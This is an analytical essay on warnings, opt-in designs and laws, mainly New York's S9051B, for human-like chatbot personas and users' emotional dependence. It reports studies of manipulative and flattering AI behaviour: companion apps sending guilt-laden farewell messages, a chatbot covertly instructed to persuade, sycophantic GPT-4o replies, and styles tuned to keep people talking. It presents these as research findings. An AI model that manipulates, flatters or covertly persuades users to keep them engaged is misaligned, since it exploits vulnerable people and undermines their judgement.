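Suppose an assistant has 1,000 users, of whom 200 are vulnerable to emotional dependence. Without a warning, 60% of the vulnerable users and 30% of the rest turn on the human-like style. That makes 360 people, a third of them vulnerable. The table shows what three warnings might do.

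| Warning | Vulnerable users who opt in | Others who opt in | Vulnerable share of the setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 240 | 33% |
| Halves opt-in among the others only | 120 | 120 | 50% |
| Halves opt-in in both groups | 60 | 120 | 33% |
| Halves opt-in among the vulnerable only | 60 | 240 | 20% |

A warning that deters only low-risk users cuts the number of people in the setting from 360 to 240 but leaves all 120 vulnerable users in it. If the warning instead deters only vulnerable users, 300 people remain in the setting, but 60 vulnerable users stay out. A company that counted only total opt-ins would wrongly choose the first warning, which keeps no vulnerable users out.

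Sorting harms nobody by itself. The 120 vulnerable users would have turned on the style anyway, and having fewer other users doesn't make their conversations worse. But sorting can look harmful in a company's statistics. Suppose the style harms one in ten vulnerable users and one in a hundred of the rest. If a warning deters only low-risk users, the proportion of the style's users who are harmed rises from 4% to 5.5%, even though the number harmed falls from about 14 to about 13.

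Harm follows if the company then tunes the setting to the people who use it most. If each vulnerable user sends three times as many messages as anyone else, vulnerable users send 60% of the setting's messages without a warning and 75% with a warning that only sorts users. If the company trained the style on those conversations and rewarded whatever kept them going, it would fit the style to the people least able to stop. Such tuning can lead to the kind of manipulation seen in companion apps. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 real farewells on the most downloaded apps and describes emotionally loaded messages that appear just as the user is saying goodbye.

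Weaker safeguards would also do harm. A company might relax its monitoring in the setting because it assumes everyone there has accepted the risk. Extra protection would make more sense, because a setting where half the users are vulnerable is an efficient place to put it.

The example's 20% is far above OpenAI's 0.15% estimate for heightened attachment, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also cites. If 0.15% of people were vulnerable, sorting would raise the vulnerable share of people in the setting only from 0.3% to 0.6%, and tuning to heavy users would matter only if vulnerable people talked far more than the rest. But the estimate covers people who already show signs of attachment in a given week, so it probably leaves out many who are prone to it.

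### Warnings that people see and ignore

Many people accept terms of service without reading them, and they would probably skip small print beside a switch too. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) cites research on computer security and privacy in which people stopped paying attention to warnings that were frequent or badly explained. More intrusive warnings can be effective, but they interrupt what people are doing. People won't get used to a warning that appears only once, at the switch, but a user may have forgotten it six months later, when she is much more attached to the assistant.

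Even a warning that people notice may not stop them from going ahead. Trigger warnings, which tell people that material may upset them, are a useful comparison because their supporters also argue that they help people choose whether to continue, according to the British Psychological Society's article *Do trigger warnings work as intended?* (2023).

Bridgland, Jones and Bellet did a meta-analysis of 12 studies of content warnings, most of which included some trauma survivors. *Caution*, a summary from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that warnings made people more anxious beforehand but no less distressed afterwards. People who got a warning viewed the material about as often as people who didn't. They also understood the material no better, though this finding doesn't cover whether they understood the risk of viewing it.

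Instagram blurs some graphic images and puts a warning over them, partly so that people with mental health problems can avoid them. *Curiosity Disturbed the Cat* (Bridgland, Bellet and Takarangi, 2023) reports two studies in which 80% to 85% of participants wanted to uncover a blurred image or chose to do so. Participants with more severe symptoms of conditions such as depression were no more likely to leave it covered.

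The same pattern appeared outside the laboratory. Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (2025) reports on 261 people aged 17 to 25 who kept a diary of the trigger warnings they saw over a week. Nearly 90% of those who saw a warning went on to view the material, mostly out of curiosity, and people with more symptoms of trauma, anxiety or depression were no more likely to avoid it. A thesis from the same university, *Is forewarned forearmed?*, suggests that vulnerable people may be the least likely to be deterred.

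These warnings don't quite fit the sorting example, because they deter hardly anyone, vulnerable or not. If a warning about a chatbot's persona worked the same way, nearly all 360 people in the example would still opt in. Bridgland suggests that short, vague warnings make people want to find out what they are missing, so a switch marked only "may be emotionally intense" could lead some people to opt in out of curiosity.

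The comparison is limited because looking at an image takes a second, while a persona can stay on for months. Curiosity may therefore explain why people try a setting but not why they keep it. A warning about a persona can also be more specific than "sensitive content". Still, tests of AI warnings should examine whether people at risk respond differently from everyone else, as the studies of images and diaries did, but few have.

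### Overdraft notices

A warning at the switch reaches people before they decide, as did the consent requests that a US rule required from banks for overdraft fees. UK regulators tried notices that came after the decision. Caflisch, Grubb and colleagues (2018) found in *Two Studies of Overdraft Alerts* that the results depended heavily on when a notice arrived and whether customers had to ask for it.

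From 2012, banks sent customers a yearly summary of their charges, which had no effect on what they paid. From 2013, the big banks offered text alerts to anyone who signed up, but only 3% to 8% of customers did. The competition regulator then ordered banks to enrol customers automatically by February 2018. In a field experiment at two banks, fewer than 2% of customers opted out at the bank where they could only opt out online, and fewer than 10% did at the bank where they could also opt out by replying to a text.

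The final published version of *Sending Out an SMS* (Grubb, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) reports that automatic alerts cut charges for unpaid bills and for overdrafts that customers hadn't arranged in advance by 17% to 19%. Charges for arranged overdrafts fell by 4% to 8%. The alerts told customers that they would be charged unless they moved money into the account by a deadline a few hours away. Earlier warnings, sent when a balance was getting low, added no statistically significant benefit.

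The alerts mostly helped customers act sooner, with more of them moving money across before the deadline. Average balances hardly changed, and customers didn't log in more often.

Whether the alerts protected the people at greatest risk depends on whether savings are measured as a share of charges or in pounds. *Sending out an SMS*, a research paper for Britain's financial regulator, reports that customers who rarely incurred charges could avoid as much as half of them, while heavy users still incurred most of theirs. In pounds, though, the estimated savings were often largest among heavy users, who had more charges to avoid. Those estimates are uncertain because the group is small. A chatbot company should likewise report both the percentage fall in opt-ins among vulnerable users and the number of people that represents.

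A company could copy several features of the overdraft alerts, such as automatic enrolment and good timing. But the texts worked partly because they told people about a charge, when it would apply and how to avoid it. A user who has spent three hours talking to a chatbot faces no such charge or deadline, and may also have no remedy. Grubb and colleagues found that people could have avoided more than half of overdrafts by using cheaper money available to them, but a lonely user may have nobody else to talk to.

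### Labels that tell people what they already know

The simplest warning for a chatbot is that it isn't a person. In two large experiments published in 2026, this made no measurable difference.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults each discuss a government policy with a chatbot instructed to persuade them without revealing that aim. People who saw no label moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale, and those who saw a prominent AI label before and during the conversation moved 13.1. The label also didn't make the chatbot seem colder or more manipulative.

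Nearly 98% of participants who saw the label remembered it, but they didn't need it to know that they had been talking to an AI. Even without a label, at least 98% knew this, and 29.5% of the unlabelled group wrongly remembered having seen a label.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the other experiment, which asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict in their lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable. One group saw no banner above the chat. A second saw "This chatbot is AI, not human", and a third saw a warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. A fourth saw that warning with an added line about harm to relationships and wellbeing.

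The plain AI banner had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The two warnings about sycophancy lowered trust in the chatbot and made people slightly less likely to say they would use it again, by 0.15 standard deviations for the shorter warning and 0.11 for the longer one. But neither warning significantly changed how far people believed they were in the right, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues conclude that such warnings may offer a false sense of protection.

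That conclusion is a little stronger than the figures support. The warnings reduced people's belief that they were in the right by an estimated 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, only slightly less than the 0.11 reduction in trust in the chatbot's performance. Only one of the two results is statistically significant, and both are close to the threshold. The team had decided beforehand that an effect below 0.15 would be too small to matter, but the data can't rule out a reduction of 0.19 or 0.20. The warnings may therefore have helped slightly, but they clearly didn't cancel the effect of the flattery.

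### Disclosing what the assistant is trying to do

One disclosure did reduce the chatbot's influence. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the AI label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim. This group's views moved only 6.3 points, about half as far as the others'. They also argued back more and rated the chatbot about five points colder.

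A warning can tell people something new and still have little effect on their judgement, as the warning about sycophancy did. The successful disclosure described what the chatbot would do in that conversation, while the sycophancy banner described only what it "may" do. The subject also mattered, since it's presumably easier to discount an argument about government policy than a compliment. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues cite earlier research in which flattery influenced people even when they recognised it as insincere.

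The best warning for a persona switch is probably a specific statement of what the setting does. It might read, "This setting makes the assistant talk like a friend. It will say it enjoys your company, though it has no life between your conversations. In a month-long trial, people were sadder to stop using an assistant like this." That covers the assistant's behaviour, a fact the user may forget and a consequence she may not expect. If the company also tuned the style to keep people talking, an honest warning would have to include that. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that such a disclosure is only as reliable as the company making it, so they want disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

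Nobody has shown that a statement like this would deter the right people. Neither experiment let participants choose a persona. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also required everyone to exchange at least two messages with the chatbot, so their study can't show whether a disclosure makes people decline to use it.

### Can a reminder hurt?

People who are attached to a chatbot generally know it isn't human. *Digital Companionship* (2025), an interview study, found that most Replika users felt a connection at least as strong as a human one but did not treat the chatbot as genuinely human. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes someone who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one chatbot and grieved when an update made it colder, even though they knew it wasn't human.

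In their February 2026 opinion paper about reminders and isolated users, Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, argue from such cases that regular reminders could do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* sets out their reasoning. Many people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip. People feel closer to whoever they confide in, human or not. A reminder that the chatbot is a machine may therefore encourage people to confide in it and become attached.

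The two researchers also argue that a reminder could cause distress. In an interview with Higley (2026) in *Ask the expert*, Campos-Castillo describes a "bittersweet paradox" in which people take comfort from a chatbot but are sad that it is artificial. A reminder brings that sadness to mind, possibly when they have nobody else to talk to. The researchers fear that in extreme cases this could contribute to suicidal thoughts.

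Both arguments are plausible, but neither is based on a trial of reminders. One might object that if a reminder is useless because people already know the fact, it can't also be dangerous to tell them. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo could reply that a reminder changes what someone is thinking about without changing what she knows. For example, a widow knows that her husband is dead but may not want a message about it every three hours.

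The experiments are somewhat reassuring about ordinary users. The AI label didn't make Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants feel colder towards the chatbot, and the "not human" banner didn't make people feel less understood or cared for. But these were adults in a single conversation, few of whom were likely to be attached to the chatbot, so the results are weak evidence about isolated people who use a companion every night. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's worry also applies much more to repeated reminders, which New York and California now require of companion chatbots, than to one warning at the switch. A user normally reads that warning before becoming attached to the new persona.

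The disagreement about timing is sharper. An article in Tech Policy Press suggests limiting periodic reminders to emotional or intimate conversations, so that they don't interrupt people who aren't at risk. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) likewise proposes that an assistant notify users when a conversation shifts from a task to emotional support. But Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders could do the most harm in these conversations.

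The notice's content may matter more than its timing. Reading "I am not human" gives an upset person nothing to do. A notice could at least direct her to other support, such as a friend she mentioned last week, or a crisis line if she may be in danger. Trials could compare the two kinds of notice, provided that someone monitored participants closely for distress.

### Other designs for the switch

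A company could also change when people choose or how long the choice lasts. The table lists four ways to do this. Researchers have tried something like the first, but no comparable trial has tested the other three on a chatbot's persona.

| Design | What it might add | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts during use | Reach people whose lives have changed since they opted in | They upset people or become routine |
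| A cooling-off period before the style starts | Prevents a choice made on one bad night | It mainly deters people who were only mildly interested |
| A comprehension check | Shows whether people understood the warning | Attached users pass it easily |
| An opt-in that expires | Ends use that continues only through inattention | It takes away a familiar persona |

Elangovan and colleagues tested warnings with a browser extension that checks each chatbot reply for fourteen kinds of problem, including flattery and claims of human feeling. When it finds one, it puts a small marker under the reply that the user can click for an explanation. After two weeks, nearly all participants said they were more aware of AI's possible harms, and one reported putting less emotion into prompts after noticing how much the chatbot flattered them. But greater awareness didn't necessarily lead to a clear change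 in behaviour. With only 45 participants, all frequent users, the study is too small to show whether such warnings protect a vulnerable minority.

By default, the extension checks the chatbot's replies with a model from a different company. This is worth copying, because a company that profits from long conversations has a reason to write weak prompts. But people have to install an extension, and few British bank customers signed up even for free texts that could save them money. Prompts would reach far more people if they were on by default.

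A cooling-off period could help someone who turns on the warm style the week after her divorce. During a two-day wait, she might start to feel differently or call somebody, but she might also turn to a companion app that has no waiting period. Waiting would be easiest for people who can readily do without the style, so the delay could end up sorting people much as an ineffective warning does.

A comprehension check would require users to answer a question or two before the style turned on. This is the most direct way to find out whether a warning informs people, but it protects them poorly, because someone can know that a chatbot has no feelings and still depend on it. The questions would have to cover less familiar facts, such as that warmth training can make a model less accurate. Even then, the check might mostly exclude people who read slowly or dislike quizzes.

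An opt-in that expires applies the default effect repeatedly, because the assistant returns to the plain persona after, say, a month unless the user renews. Suppose that 90% of the vulnerable users in the earlier example renew each month, compared with 60% of the others. Without a warning, 120 vulnerable users and 240 others start in the setting. After six renewals, about 64 of the vulnerable users remain (120 × 0.9⁶) and only 11 of the others (240 × 0.6⁶). The number of vulnerable users exposed has almost halved, even though they now make up 85% of the users in the setting. A company that judged the design by that percentage would abandon it even though it was reducing exposure.

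Those renewal rates are invented, and the vulnerable users who let the style lapse might be the ones who needed the least help. Expiry could also hurt people. If the persona vanished without warning, some users might grieve, as some did when companies changed their companions without notice. It would be kinder to ask users a few days ahead whether they want to renew, and to show them how much time they had spent with the assistant and at what hours. Chatbots don't normally provide such a summary, which would resemble a bank statement, although yearly bank statements did not reduce overdrafts.

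Of the four designs, automatic prompts have the most evidence, nearly all of it from banking. Expiring opt-ins look the most promising of the untested designs because they also address changes in people's circumstances.

### Autonomy and protection

Adults may have good reasons to want a human-like assistant, since a caring chatbot can relieve loneliness for a while. A Character.AI user quoted in *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) said a chatbot "got me through a really dark time". Some Replika users in *Digital Companionship* valued being able to turn the chatbot off, which they can't do with a friend. Barring such people from human-like assistants for the sake of a minority would treat them as unable to judge what comforts them.

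Emotional support from an AI may work better when people choose it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports experiments in which people talked about an emotional experience for five minutes with either an empathetic chatbot or a human listener. The advantage of AI support depended on people having chosen it. This favours an opt-in over a warm default, which gives warmth to many people who never asked for it.

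The same research also found that talking to the chatbot shifted people's preferences even when they hadn't chosen to talk to it. This makes informed choice harder, because a user who turns on the human-like style may come to prefer chatbots to people more than she did when she made the choice. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* therefore proposes telling users at the start that emotional support from AI may reduce their preference for human connection.

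It also makes regret a less reliable measure. Someone who has drifted away from her friends and grown fond of the assistant may have no regrets. A company testing its warning would do better to ask people beforehand what they would consider a bad outcome, such as seeing less of their family, and later check whether it happened.

People may also be bad at predicting what will help them. The UBC trial's lead author told UBC News that the team had expected the chatbot to help students about as much as a texting partner would, but it didn't help as much. If psychologists who study loneliness can misjudge this, a first-year student choosing a setting probably can too.

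Companies could let adults choose the human-like voice and still protect them, by keeping every safeguard that the plain setting has and by not tuning the voice to keep people talking. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* recommends the second of these, asking regulators to separate emotional support from measures of engagement. Both steps would protect the 120 vulnerable users in the example whether or not they read the warning. The other 240 would lose very little, since few people who want a friendly voice also want it to make them feel guilty for logging off.

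Prompts would be somewhat more intrusive, but people don't always resent them. Adams, Grubb and colleagues surveyed British bank customers and found that even those who had opted out of the text alerts supported automatic enrolment. Chatbot prompts concern users' private lives as well as their bank balances, so users should be able to turn them off.

People still disagree about whether an adult who understands the risks should be allowed an assistant that says it loves her and will never leave. A better warning can't settle this, because she already knows the risks. Someone who puts autonomy first would let her have it. The arguments against are that the promise is false, that it may change what she wants, and that the company can withdraw the persona at any time.

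## Where do laws already require such a default?

From 1 January 2027, New York will come close to requiring a plain default for adults as well as children. Bill S9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, forbids chatbots from claiming feelings or flattering users unless the company has determined that the user isn't a minor. Most laws elsewhere require chatbots to disclose that they are machines, or restrict them only when the company knows the user is a child.

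### What New York restricts

The final text, New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features". Seven of them describe a human-like persona. Under these, a chatbot may not:

- suggest that it is human or alive, or has human emotions
- imply a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a position of authority
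- offer personal opinions or make emotional appeals, even when asked
- flatter the user or behave sycophantically
- bring up the user's emotions beyond a direct response to what the user wrote
- use health or personal information that the user shared more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session
- deceive minors about being a machine without feelings.

An eighth item lets the state's attorney general add other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors. The last four items cover sexual material, encouragement of self-harm or drug use, encouragement to keep secrets or avoid help, and putting engagement above safety.

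The law applies to ChatGPT as well as to companion apps, because it covers any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation. It exempts systems that businesses use internally, and bots that offer only customer service, research or technical help and can't respond on other subjects.

The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), as introduced in January, would also have stopped a chatbot from calling itself "I" or "me". The Business Council, an employers' group, objected in its memo *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that a shopping assistant could no longer say "I found three options for you". Legislators dropped the pronoun ban but tightened the rule on flattery, which in the January version had restricted flattery only when the chatbot put it above the user's safety.

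Both changes fit the evidence on pronouns and flattery. The second also covers flattery, on which the proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation has no rule.

The relational reply to the girl who didn't make the football team would break the law. "I was really hoping you'd get in!" claims an emotion, and the promise to be waiting when she got home implies a relationship. The plain reply would mostly comply, though its suggestion that she tell a friend how the news felt might count as bringing up emotions she hadn't mentioned. The law would also bar the assistant from using what she had said to ask her the next day how school went.

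Other cases are harder to judge. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) cites two examples from the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit. "I'm proud of you for telling me that" could be encouragement or illegal flattery. If a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar containing peanuts, the law may bar the chatbot from using the earlier message to warn her.

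A single prohibited reply might violate New York's law, because the law covers features that produce such output "at any point". The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the forum, told the Associated Press that the broad wording could complicate enforcement (ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026).

### Does every adult get the restricted version?

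Brinsa writes that every user "gets the child's version until proven an adult". The legal text supports this, although one definition makes that less obvious.

A company may provide the restricted features only if the user is not a "covered minor" and the company has used a permitted method to determine this. A covered minor is someone the company actually knows to be under 18. If only the first condition applied, a company could avoid the law by never asking anyone's age. The Business Council complained that the two conditions conflict. The law firm Fox Rothschild concludes that the law effectively requires age checks despite the wording about actual knowledge.

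Fox Rothschild's reading is more convincing, because otherwise the second condition would have almost no effect. The law's temporary rules on age checks also support it. Under those rules, a user's own statement about her age counts only if she says she is a minor, so ticking a box marked "I am over 18" gives her no extra access.

A company must therefore give the restricted version to any New Yorker whose age it hasn't determined. Once it has determined that someone is an adult, the law allows it to give her a warm, human-like persona even if she hasn't asked for one or read a warning. The persona most adults get could depend on how companies check ages.

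| When the company checks age | What an adult who does nothing gets |
|---|---|
| Only when a user asks for the human-like style | The restricted version |
| When anyone signs up | A warm persona, if she passes and the company makes it the default |
| In the background, using account data | A warm persona, possibly without knowing about the check |

Only the first arrangement resembles the opt-in proposal for adults. The privacy group EPIC recommended something similar for social media in its *NY SAFE for Kids Act NPRM Comments* (2025). It wanted companies to turn addictive feeds off for everyone and check age only when someone asked to turn them on, so that fewer people would have to hand over personal data.

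Age checks that run in the background could undo the default for most adults. New York's rules for social media allow "age inference", which can draw on a person's activity on the platform or on information linked to an email address, according to ZwillGen's *New York’s Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026). OpenAI already predicts users' ages in most markets. If its method met New York's standards, the company could probably keep ChatGPT's warm manner for most adults there. Popular AI points out in *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (2026) that a company could also avoid checks by removing the restricted features for all New York users.

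The limit on memory gives adults another reason to pass an age check. Someone with diabetes may want meal plans that account for it, but the restricted version can't use health information from earlier conversations. If one age check turns on both memory and the warm persona, that person gets a persona they never asked for. Separate settings for memory and persona would avoid this.

New York's S9051B doesn't let minors turn on the human-like style, even with a parent's consent. Americans for Responsible Innovation would let a guardian turn it on. About half of the parents in Kim and colleagues' study preferred the relational style, but parents in New York won't be able to choose it for their children. They could still pass an age check themselves and hand over the phone.

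### Age checks as the switch

S9051B borrows its age-check standards from the SAFE for Kids Act, an earlier New York law on social media feeds. The rules under that act take effect on 25 January 2027, so for S9051B's first 24 days chatbot companies can use any reasonable method that meets its own conditions. They must offer at least two methods, one of which either doesn't use government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. They must generally delete the information immediately after the check.

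The SAFE rules limit how often an age-check method may mistake a minor for an adult. According to ZwillGen, the limit is stricter for younger children, at 1% for those aged 8 to 13 and 15% for 17-year-olds.

Companies also make the opposite mistake and fail to recognise some young adults as adults. *New York Office of the Attorney General's Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE)* (Rescorla and Cooper, 2025), a set of comments on a draft of the rules, collects estimates of how many young adults each method would miss.

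| Method | Young adults who would fail |
|---|---|
| Inference from an email address | 11% to 25% of those aged 18 to 29, depending on age and sex |
| Estimation from a photo of the face | 53% at 18, 50% at 19, 32% at 20, 11% at 21, none from 22 |
| Government photo ID | 15% of those aged 18 to 19 and about 5% of those aged 20 to 29, who have no valid ID |

Offering several methods makes failure much less likely. Email inference fails 18% of women aged 18 to 24. If failures were independent, an 18-year-old woman would fail both the email and face checks about 10% of the time (0.18 × 0.53), and all three checks about 1.4% of the time (0.18 × 0.53 × 0.15). The true figures are probably higher, because people with few records are also more likely to lack an ID.

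Extra attempts help minors too. If a 17-year-old can try two methods that each wrongly pass 15% of people her age, her chance of getting through is:

1 − (1 − 0.15)² ≈ 28%

The limits apply to each method separately, one of the gaps that the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *As Age Assurance Moves Into Practice* criticises. Even the 15% limit is hard to meet. Rescorla and Cooper report that the best face-estimation systems in a US government test had more than a 25% chance of judging a 17-year-old to be an adult. Companies can reduce such errors by requiring a higher estimated age, such as 21, but then they reject more young adults.

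The final rules set no limit on how many adults a method may reject. The Knight-Georgetown Institute argues that this encourages companies to choose methods that turn adults away. But a company may presume that someone is an adult if every method it offers is inconclusive and it does not otherwise know that the person is a minor. Some people would then get the human-like style because the checks could not determine their age.

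When the default is a plain assistant, wrongly rejecting an adult does fairly little harm. A 19-year-old who fails the age check can still get answers from the assistant, although it can't remember her asthma. Expense and privacy may be bigger problems. An accredited outside body must test each age-check method every year, and platforms must keep the results for at least ten years. The industry group NetChoice argues that this burden falls hardest on smaller services, and that screening out minors puts everyone's privacy at risk. Checking only people who ask for the human-like style would reduce the privacy risk but not the burden on smaller services.

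An age check is also a poor way to protect adults from emotional dependence, because it doesn't measure loneliness. It would immediately pass a recently widowed 60-year-old with nobody to talk to, and it might fail a contented 18-year-old student. Users also don't learn from it how the warm style might affect them.

### Disclosure, locked defaults and bans

By September 2026, twelve US states had laws on companion chatbots, counting New York's earlier law but not S9051B. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares them. All twelve require companies to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to direct users who express suicidal thoughts to sources of help. Most cover only chatbots with human-like features that can sustain a relationship, but Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that simulates human conversation,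 with exceptions for business and other narrow uses.

Laws with similar definitions can cover different chatbots. Gluck (2026) explains in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* that California and Washington define chatbots by what they can do, which may include general-purpose assistants. Oregon's definition depends on particular behaviour, such as remembering the user and asking unprompted emotional questions. A plain assistant that did neither would probably fall outside Oregon's law, so companies have a small incentive to build one.

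The laws also differ on how often a chatbot must remind users that it is AI. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) sorts eleven of the states as follows:

| Reminders during long conversations | States |
|---|---|
| Every three hours for everyone | Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island |
| Every three hours for minors only | California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon |
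| Every three hours for adults, every hour for minors | Connecticut, Washington |

These reminders do not change the persona. Under New York's earlier law, the notice must state that the AI is a computer program unable to feel human emotions, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. A companion could display that notice and still tell an adult that it had missed her. From August 2026, the European Union's AI Act also requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.

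Ten of the twelve states add limits for minors, and these come closer to a locked default. Washington's are among the most detailed. *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (Washington State Legislature, 2026) lists eight manipulative techniques, such as acting hurt when a child wants to leave, or "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment". A Washington chatbot can still be warm with a 14-year-old and compliment her essay, as long as the praise isn't designed to make her emotionally attached. New York's ban on flattery applies whether or not the flattery is meant to create attachment.

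The laws also differ in how they treat users whose age the company doesn't know. In most of the ten states, the limits apply only if the company knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor, so everyone else gets the ordinary persona. Colorado requires companies to make reasonable efforts to estimate age, and Georgia requires this when the risk of access to sexual material justifies it.

Reason Foundation's *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* argues that vague duties towards known minors push companies either to collect more personal data or to limit lawful services for all users. If companies limited their services, adults in Washington could get a less human-like assistant without any law requiring it.

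In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed a locked default for suspected minors in draft rules on human-like interactive services. A company that suspected a user was a minor would have to switch the user to a minors' mode and allow an appeal. Minors would also need a guardian's consent to use an emotional companion, a control that New York doesn't give guardians.

Some laws and bills go further and forbid companies to offer some or all companion chatbots to minors. Connecticut forbids a company to offer minors a companion chatbot if it can reasonably foresee that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. The GUARD Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would forbid companies to offer AI companions to minors and require age verification for every chatbot account.

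The GUARD Act defines a companion as a chatbot that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is designed to encourage or facilitate simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy. A company could therefore try to keep its teenage users by offering them a plain assistant, although a court might still decide that a polite, attentive chatbot facilitates emotional interaction.

A separate federal proposal would mostly require disclosure. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes a chatbot bill within the KIDS Act package that calls for transparency, mental health safeguards and breaks after three hours of uninterrupted use.

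The table compares what these rules do for someone whose age the company doesn't know.

| Rule | Type | Persona when age is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act; New York's earlier law; Rhode Island | Disclosure | Ordinary persona, with a notice |
| California, Washington, Oregon and similar states | Disclosure, plus a locked default for minors the company identifies | Ordinary persona |
| China's December 2025 draft | Disclosure, plus a locked default for suspected minors | Ordinary persona, unless the company suspects a minor |
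| New York's S9051B | Locked default | Restricted persona |
| Connecticut | Near-ban for minors | Ordinary persona for adults; the company risks liability if the user is a minor |
| GUARD Act, as introduced | Ban on companions for minors | No access until the company verifies age |

Of these, only S9051B makes a plainer persona the starting point for people of unknown age.

### Do locked defaults hold?

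The closest large-scale evidence comes from Instagram's Teen Accounts, which start with restrictions on who can contact a teenager and what content appears. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen them. Meta, which owns Instagram, said in April 2025 that 97% of users aged 13 to 15 had kept the restrictions.

That is far more than a default usually achieves when people can change it freely. But Meta counted only accounts it had already identified as belonging to young teenagers, so the figure excludes a 14-year-old who signed up as an adult. The restrictions also leave in place most of what teenagers like about Instagram. A teenager who misses a chatbot's affection may have more reason than an Instagram user to pester a parent or lie about her age.

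Parents use controls much less when they have to turn them on. The Washington Post reported in January 2024 that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision turned on at the end of 2022. The two figures measure different features, but together they suggest that many families keep the default, whether or not it is protective. Neither measures whether the children were safer.

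### Who should have to act?

*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, proposes that parents identify children so that adults don't have to prove their age. Parents could turn on a "child flag" in a phone's or computer's operating system, and apps with age-restricted material would have to check for it and block flagged users. Ambrose also favours better parental controls, and advises legislators against age checks for everyone, reliance on warning labels, and "scapegoating" sycophancy.

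A flag would spare most adults an age check, and a parent would have to set it only once per device. But it would be opt-in, so children whose parents did nothing would get the adult version. The low use of Instagram's supervision tools suggests there would be many such children. In a related approach, California requires app developers to request a signal about a user's age from the operating system or app store, according to a California Legislature committee analysis. If such signals covered most children, New York's case for checking adults would be weaker.

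Supporters of S9051B reply that the danger extends beyond children whose parents are worried about companion apps. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that helped develop the bill, argues in its fact sheet *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) that more young people use general-purpose chatbots than companion apps, and that these chatbots can do the same harm. Like Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group worries about children who start by using a chatbot for homework and move on to personal matters. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in the state Assembly, said legislators had to act to prevent deaths like that of Adam Raine, a teenager whose family blames ChatGPT for his suicide.

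Supporters can point out that companies must delete age-check data and offer an alternative to showing the company an ID. These protections reduce the privacy risk, but an adult who wants the human-like style must still let the company determine her age.

The evidence supports ITIF's position on warning labels, but not its position on sycophancy. Affirmation had small effects in the three-week trial by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, and the participants were adults, but the results still justify a rule on flattery. New York's version would be easier to follow if it defined the term.

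Technology companies also object that the law will damage useful tools. Brinsa reports that Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, expects companies to restrict tutoring, homework help and coding assistants, and thinks the law's vague wording raises free-speech problems. The worry about tutors seems exaggerated with regard to tone, since a tutor can teach well without claiming to have feelings. The limit on memory is more serious, because a tutor that learned last week that a student has dyslexia might not be able to use that fact today.

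## How much would a new default change reliance overall?

A plain default changes the assistant only for passive users, so its overall effect on reliance depends on how many of them there are and how much style affects those users' reliance. No chatbot trial has measured either number, but an experiment with electricity prices in California shows how to measure both.

### Passive customers in Sacramento

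*Default Effects and Follow-On Behavior* (Fowlie, Wolfram and colleagues, 2017) studied a pricing plan that Sacramento's public electricity supplier ran in the summers of 2012 and 2013. On twelve days each summer, customers on the plan paid 75 cents per kilowatt-hour from 4 to 7 pm, at least four times the normal price. The rest of the time they paid slightly less than usual.

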